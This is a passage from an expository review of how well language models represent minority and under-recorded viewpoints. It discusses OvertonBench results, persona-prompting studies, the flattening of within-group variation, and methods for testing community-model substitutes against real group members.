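Survey methods can also test a finished system. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, built OvertonBench with 1,208 participants chosen to represent the United States. The participants judged eight models' answers to 60 questions, 15 political and 45 taken from PRISM. They wrote their own views, voted on one another's statements, and rated from 1 to 5 how well each answer represented their perspective.

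Software then grouped people who had voted alike, without using their party, race or religion. It found about seven groups per PRISM question and nearly ten per political question. Members approved of 85% of the statements from their own group and 49% of those from other groups, so the divisions seem real, if somewhat blurred. A group counts as represented when its members' average rating is at least 4, and a model's score on a question is

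groups represented / all groups.

The models' average scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41. Even when a group counted as represented if any of the eight models represented it, the score was only 0.69, so nearly a third of the viewpoints were missing from every model's answers. On gun control, where people fell into six groups, seven of the models represented none of them. In an automated version of the test, three newer models scored between 0.19 and 0.35 on the political questions, about the same range as the older ones.

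None of this requires a corpus from the people whose view is missing. Suppose a team recruits some members of a small church to test its pool's answer on organ donation. If they vote alike and give the answer an average rating of 2, the pool lacks their view, even if no member has ever posted about the subject. The team can use their written statements to work out roughly what to add, then repeat the test. A team can therefore choose communities by the gap they would fill, which was not done for any of the pools described earlier.

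The team does have to recruit those members deliberately. The published percentages suggest that about 60 people answered each question, and a random sample of that size has only a 45% chance of including anyone from a group that makes up 1% of the population. Some of the viewpoint groups were also tiny. On diversity programmes, one of the four groups held 1.7% of the participants, probably a single person, and one person's rating is a weak basis for calling a viewpoint represented.

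An automated judge can save a team from repeating a survey, but it can't replace the first one. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranked the models much as people did, but it needed each participant's written view and some of their ratings.

### What better fieldwork can fix

Online panels leave out everyone who is offline, which is most people in low-income countries, and PRISM also required English. The survey behind Community Alignment matched its Indian sample to the country on age, gender, education and region, yet half of the participants chose to read the questions in English, which most Indians don't speak. Interviewers who visit people at home and read the questions aloud in the local language can largely solve this problem. The World Values Survey, one of the sources of GlobalOpinionQA, does most of its interviews in person. In-person interviews cost far more than an online panel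 but require no new technology.

Small groups are harder to survey because a national sample contains so few of their members. If half of a group holds some view, a random sample of n members will usually put the figure within about 1/√n of the truth. With 1,000 people, that is about 3 percentage points. A group that makes up 1% of the population would have about ten people in a sample of 1,000, and the margin would be about 30 points, which is too wide to be useful. Narrow categories, such as young women of one religion, have the same problem.

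Surveys can reach enough members of a small group by interviewing extra people from it and giving each of them less weight in the national average. A sample of 400 people from the group gives a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. The survey team has to find those people first, and official lists may not help. The US census, for example, doesn't ask about religion. Simulated respondents are a poor substitute. When Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each returning participant, it got the overall ranking of the models roughly right but predicted each person's judgments far less accurately than that person's own earlier answers did.

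Researchers also decide what to ask. Poole-Dayan and colleagues piloted their political questions with 100 people and dropped those that nearly everyone answered the same way or that participants considered unimportant. That is sensible for a national test, but a question that matters intensely to 1% of the country would look unimportant in such a pilot. It would help to talk to members of small groups before writing the questionnaire, and to let people raise their own subjects, as PRISM does.

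A multiple-choice survey records which option someone chose, but not why they chose it or how they would put it in their own words. A model trained on surveys can predict that 70% of a group opposes a proposal, but not their reasons. This makes it useful for averages but much less useful for an Overton answer, where the main model needs a comment to work from. Community Alignment partly solves this, because participants explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons, but they were explaining why they liked a chatbot's answer rather than arguing for a view of their own.

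Interviewers can ask people why and record what they say, but the survey then becomes as slow and expensive as the speech projects. It would be cheaper to start with a short survey of the whole population to find out which groups disagree with the pool's answers and how large they are, and then interview only those groups at length.

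## Prompts, outsiders' descriptions and generated text as substitutes

A team that lacks the money or contacts to interview members of every missing group can instead use what outsiders have written about those groups, ask a strong model to speak as a member, or have a model generate the missing text. All three methods are quick and cheap and usually produce fluent comments, so fluency is weak evidence that members would recognise the views as their own.

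### Descriptions by outsiders

The continent models in *Modular Pluralism* are the main test of training on descriptions. Adding the African or Asian model brought answers 5% to 7% closer to surveys from the countries tested on that continent. The gain seems specific to the region, because the match with other countries held steady. If the added model's comment had helped only by spreading out the probabilities, that match should have improved too.

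It is less clear what the models had learned. Their training text came from CultureBank, which Shi and colleagues built from English comments, many of them under hashtags such as "#cultureshock". None of its 36 topics is politics or government. In the TikTok part, 13% of the descriptions concern social norms and etiquette, 8% concern food and dining, and 0.7% concern religious practices. Descriptions of tipping and spicy food give a model little basis for answering survey questions about democracy. The small model's comments may mainly prompt the main model to use what it already associates with Africa or Asia. A useful control would be to ask the same small model, without the extra training, to comment as a Nigerian, because if that helped as much, the descriptions would have added nothing.

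CultureBank also leaves out dissenting opinions. Shi and colleagues told the model that summarised each cluster of comments to include "only the dominating opinion" if the comments conflicted. The agreement figure shows that some people dissented, but not what they thought.

In their own tests, fine-tuning the model Mixtral on these descriptions raised the similarity of its answers to international poll results from 79.5 to 81.8. Another test measured how well the model predicted whether Americans or Indians would judge that one statement follows from another. Mixtral's score rose by 1.6 points for Americans, the better-recorded group, and by 0.5 for Indians.

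Answers to American survey questions also got worse when the culture models replaced the partisan models. The score, on which lower is better, rose from 0.27 to 0.42 with LLaMA2-13B and from 0.35 to 0.48 with ChatGPT. Using both sets together barely helped (0.42 and 0.47), possibly because the main model picks a single comment in this test and a larger pool contains more irrelevant ones. It did raise value coverage, from 15% to 25% with LLaMA2-13B and from 29% to 38% with ChatGPT, but roughly doubling the number of comments would probably raise coverage anyway.

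### Asking a strong model to speak for a community

A strong model may contain enough information about a community to make a separate community model unnecessary. On health questions, for example, simply asking for diverse perspectives mostly worked better than using the pool of partisan models.

In *Handle with CARE*, Wen, Lim and Ma (2026) tested this on Reddit. They collected 9,947 comments from 207 forums on 2,166 news articles about the coronavirus, all from 2020. Two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote one comment per post under each of three conditions: the prompt didn't identify the forum, gave only its name, or gave its name, its official description and an instruction to reason step by step about the community's values. GPT-5 then labelled the tone of every real and simulated comment, and the researchers classed each tone as positive, negative or neutral.

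Giving Gemini 3.1 Pro just the forum's name made it much better at reproducing the forums' general profiles. When the researchers ranked the forums by how positive their comments were, or by how much their attitudes varied, the simulated order came much closer to the real one. Gemini 2.5 Pro also improved, but it did best only with the description and the reasoning.

Most of the gain disappeared on individual posts. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the community's attitude 59% of the time without the name and 63% with it. There was little room for improvement on this measure, since even the most upvoted real comment matched only 68% of the time. But the model's tone was also often wrong. It matched the tone of one of the real comments on 36% of posts without the name and 42% with it, counting synonyms as matches. The name improved the tone match in 95 forums and worsened it in 75. When the model had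 the description and the reasoning, it wrote almost exactly the right amount of sarcasm overall, but its tone fitted individual posts less well than with the name alone.

Prompting may reduce the need for fine-tuning, at least when a user wants a community's general outlook, but it probably doesn't reduce the need for text. A forum's name is useful in a prompt because Gemini's training text included a good deal about the forum, and quite possibly the forum's own posts. Wen and colleagues kept only forums that had posted about the pandemic at least twice a month for nine months or more and had reacted to many of the same articles. These criteria excluded 95% of the 4,206 forums they started with. If a group never had a forum, a prompt can only name the group itself, and much of the text that mentions a group by name is written by outsiders.

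### Insiders' answers and outsiders' imitations

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tests whether models told to speak from a group's perspective answer more like members of that group or like outsiders imitating them. The researchers recruited 3,200 people in the United States and studied 16 identities defined by race, gender, age or disability. Some participants answered open questions as themselves, while others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers compared both sets of answers with those of four models from 2023.

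For some groups, the models' answers were closer to outsiders' imitations than to group members' own answers. This was true in 18 of 24 comparisons (six measures for each of four models) when the question was what it is like to be a person with impaired vision in America. It was true in 16 comparisons for non-binary people and 23 for White people. When GPT-4 gave its views on immigration as a person with impaired vision, it wrote that it could not fully see the images of crowds at the border, whereas a blind person would presumably have discussed immigration itself.

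Wang and colleagues argue that this happens because web text rarely identifies its author, and text that names a group is at least as likely to come from an outsider as from a member. White Americans seldom mention being White, and sighted people often write about blindness. The same should apply to any group that outsiders write about more than members do, including many under-recorded groups. Giving the model a typical name, such as Darnell Pierre, instead of "a Black man" usually brought its answers closer to those of Black participants, but no name indicates that someone is blind.

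A model can still predict a group's judgments better than a human outsider can. In *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), people made larger errors when they predicted the judgments of the other sex, especially when women predicted men's, while the errors of GPT-OSS 120B, an open model, stayed fairly stable. But men and women are about as well recorded as any group. *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) compared human answers with model answers for Bangladeshi personas defined by religion, gender or politics. The human answers got higher ratings in every category on qualities such as credibility and empathy.

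### Too little variety within groups

Wang and colleagues also found that nearly all the models gave less varied answers than people did. When the researchers sorted answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-4 typically covered only three. They attribute this to the training objective, which rewards a model for producing likely text. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, didn't solve the problem. At a temperature of 1.4, GPT-4 wrote nonsense, and its answers were still less varied in meaning than people's.

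Studies of newer models find a related problem: they treat a person's group as far more informative than it is. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, measured this with the share of variation in answers that group membership explains,

η² = variance between groups / (variance between groups + variance within groups).

Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but they explained up to 67% in the models' answers. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) used 14,000 respondents from 28 European countries. The variation explained by a respondent's description, as a share of the total variation in the real answers, was 0.19 for people, 0.47 for GPT-5-mini and 0.62 for Gemini.

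A model can produce a high η² just by understating the variation within groups. Suppose two equally large groups average 4 and 6 on a ten-point scale, and the standard deviation within each is 2. The variance between groups is 1 and the variance within them is 4, so η² is 0.2. If a model gets both averages right but halves the standard deviation, η² rises to 0.5. Chen and colleagues found that models also exaggerate the gaps between groups, by a factor of two to four. The larger models they tested did this at least as much as the smallest one, although the strongest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is no longer state of the art.

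Models don't always exaggerate the differences between groups. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026), models often gave very similar answers when playing members of groups that differ substantially in real life. Shrinking every difference by the same amount therefore wouldn't correct the problem.

Adding randomness can also hide the problem. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, found that opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated among simulated Americans as among real ones. Higher temperature, instructions to be diverse and invented life stories all weakened the correlations, but only by making the answers more random. With one model, the consistency of a simulated person's answers over ten days fell to between 33% and 59% of the human level. Their method,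 which gives each persona a level of political engagement, a set of priorities and some disagreements with its party, did better at the same level of consistency, though its errors were still larger than those between two samples of real people.

Prompting a model to answer as a member of a group can even move its answers further from that group's. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026), 23 open models rated how offensive, polite or intimate short texts were, with and without instructions to answer as a certain kind of person. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black participants rated comments 0.052 more offensive than the average participant did. Telling models tuned to follow instructions to answer as a Black person raised their ratings by 0.080, which left them further from Black participants' ratings than they were without the prompt. In the untuned versions of the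 same models, naming a group improved the average match for every group.

### Generated and translated text

A team could also have a strong model write a corpus in the missing group's own language and fine-tune a community model on it. But if the strong model has little information about the group, the corpus will probably express the majority's opinions instead.

Suppose 20% of a group supports a proposal that 70% of everyone else supports. A model writes 5,000 posts about the proposal as members of the group. If it draws on real knowledge of the group for 30% of the posts and on majority opinion for the others, support in the corpus is

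0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.55.

Generating five million posts would give the same figure. The community model trained on them would write the group's language well, but its output would indicate that most members are in favour, when only one in five is.

Such a model could still look like an improvement. If the group makes up 15% of the population, leaving it out of a pool's average causes an error of 0.15 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 0.075. Including the generated version reduces the error to 0.15 × (0.55 − 0.2), or about 0.053. But because the group now appears on the list of models, people have little reason to look for its real views. A member who asks what the group thinks also gets a figure that is wrong by 0.35.

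Translating other people's posts into the group's language is worse in this respect, because the posts still express their authors' opinions and support stays at 70%. The translations may still teach a model vocabulary and grammar. Translating members' own words into a larger language is much safer, because the opinions remain theirs even if the translation loses some nuance.

No one seems to have published a measurement of this effect for a corpus generated in a small group's language. The nearest case is *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026), which used English prompts and had models predict survey answers instead of generating posts. The models received 60-word descriptions of real respondents in 12 countries, including their religion and values, and predicted their answers to six questions. Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the predictions by that of the real answers.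 The table shows some of the results for the most accurate model, a version of Tulu 3 70B fine-tuned on answers to other questions from the same survey.

| Country | Correct predictions | Share of the real spread that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | 53.5% | 87% |
| United States | 53.1% | 73% |
| Brazil | 51.1% | 55% |
| Bangladesh | 62.9% | 33% |
| Kenya | 51.7% | 25% |
| Ethiopia | 66.5% | 16% |
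| Nigeria | 60.9% | 11% |

The model was right more often about Nigerians than about Americans, although it had almost eliminated the differences among Nigerians. It could do this by predicting the most common answer for nearly all of them. A team that checked only accuracy would conclude that the model understood Nigerians better than it understood Americans.

One question was whether a man is justified in beating his wife, answered on a scale from 1 (never) to 10. The model predicted 1 for all 1,544 respondents. Real answers in Kenya averaged 3.4 and varied widely. The prediction is wrong as a report of Kenyan opinion, even though most people would want "never" to be the model's own answer. A corpus of "Kenyan" posts generated by this model would probably hide a disagreement that anyone working on domestic violence needs to know about.

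Some narrowing is unavoidable because people who fit the same description still differ. Ziaei estimates that the best possible guess from the descriptions alone would keep about 31% of the spread. The results for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya kept less than that.

Much of the loss came from instruction tuning. The untuned Llama model behind Tulu 3 varied its answers somewhat too much, and did so equally for Western and non-Western countries. After the first stage of tuning, 81% of the spread remained for the Western countries and 43% for the others. Together with Occhipinti and colleagues' results, this suggests that teams that have to generate text should at least try an untuned model.

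The training objective also matters. Ziaei rewarded a smaller model according to how common each answer was among real respondents, and only 21% of the spread remained. If people split 60–40, always giving the more common answer earns an average reward of 0.6, while matching the split earns 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. The objective that Suh and colleagues used for SubPOP doesn't have this flaw, because its penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the survey's shares.

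### Testing a substitute

A team can test any substitute by comparing its answers with those of group members whose words were not used to build it. The questions should be new, because a model may have seen published survey results and old forum posts during training. *Handle with CARE* may have this weakness, because its comments had been public for years.

The substitute should then have to beat a simple guess. Chen and colleagues used half of their survey respondents to build a lookup table of the most common answer among people with the same traits. They then tested the table and four models on people from the other half. On American questions, the best model tied with the table at 59% correct. On questions about values in 63 countries, every model did worse than the table, by 11 to 22 percentage points. The models were much better at estimating how a whole population's answers divide,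 especially when the researchers asked for probabilities instead of a single answer, so a team should ask for probabilities.

A small group may have no survey data, but the average of similar groups can serve as an estimate. In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, Wang (2026) had two small models answer 42 survey questions as people from 30 European countries. Adding the country's name to a basic description raised the typical correlation with the real national averages from −0.03 to 0.52, but averaging the results of neighbouring countries still came closer to the real levels than either model did. A stronger model might beat that average, but a team should check this before relying on one.

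The comparison has to include the spread of answers. If half of a group answers 1 and half answers 5, a substitute that always answers 3 has the right average but gives an answer that nobody in the group gave. With only 50 randomly chosen members, the estimated standard deviation will usually be within about 20% of the true value, which is easily accurate enough to detect a loss like the one for Nigeria.

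For Overton answers, the team also needs to test the comments. Members could rate comments by other members, by outsiders imitating them and by the substitute, without knowing which is which. If the substitute's comments score no better than the outsiders', the substitute has only added another outside description of the group to the pool. The team can still use the members' own answers by putting them in a collection for retrieval, as *Mod-Guide* does, if the members consent, and recruiting different members for the next test.
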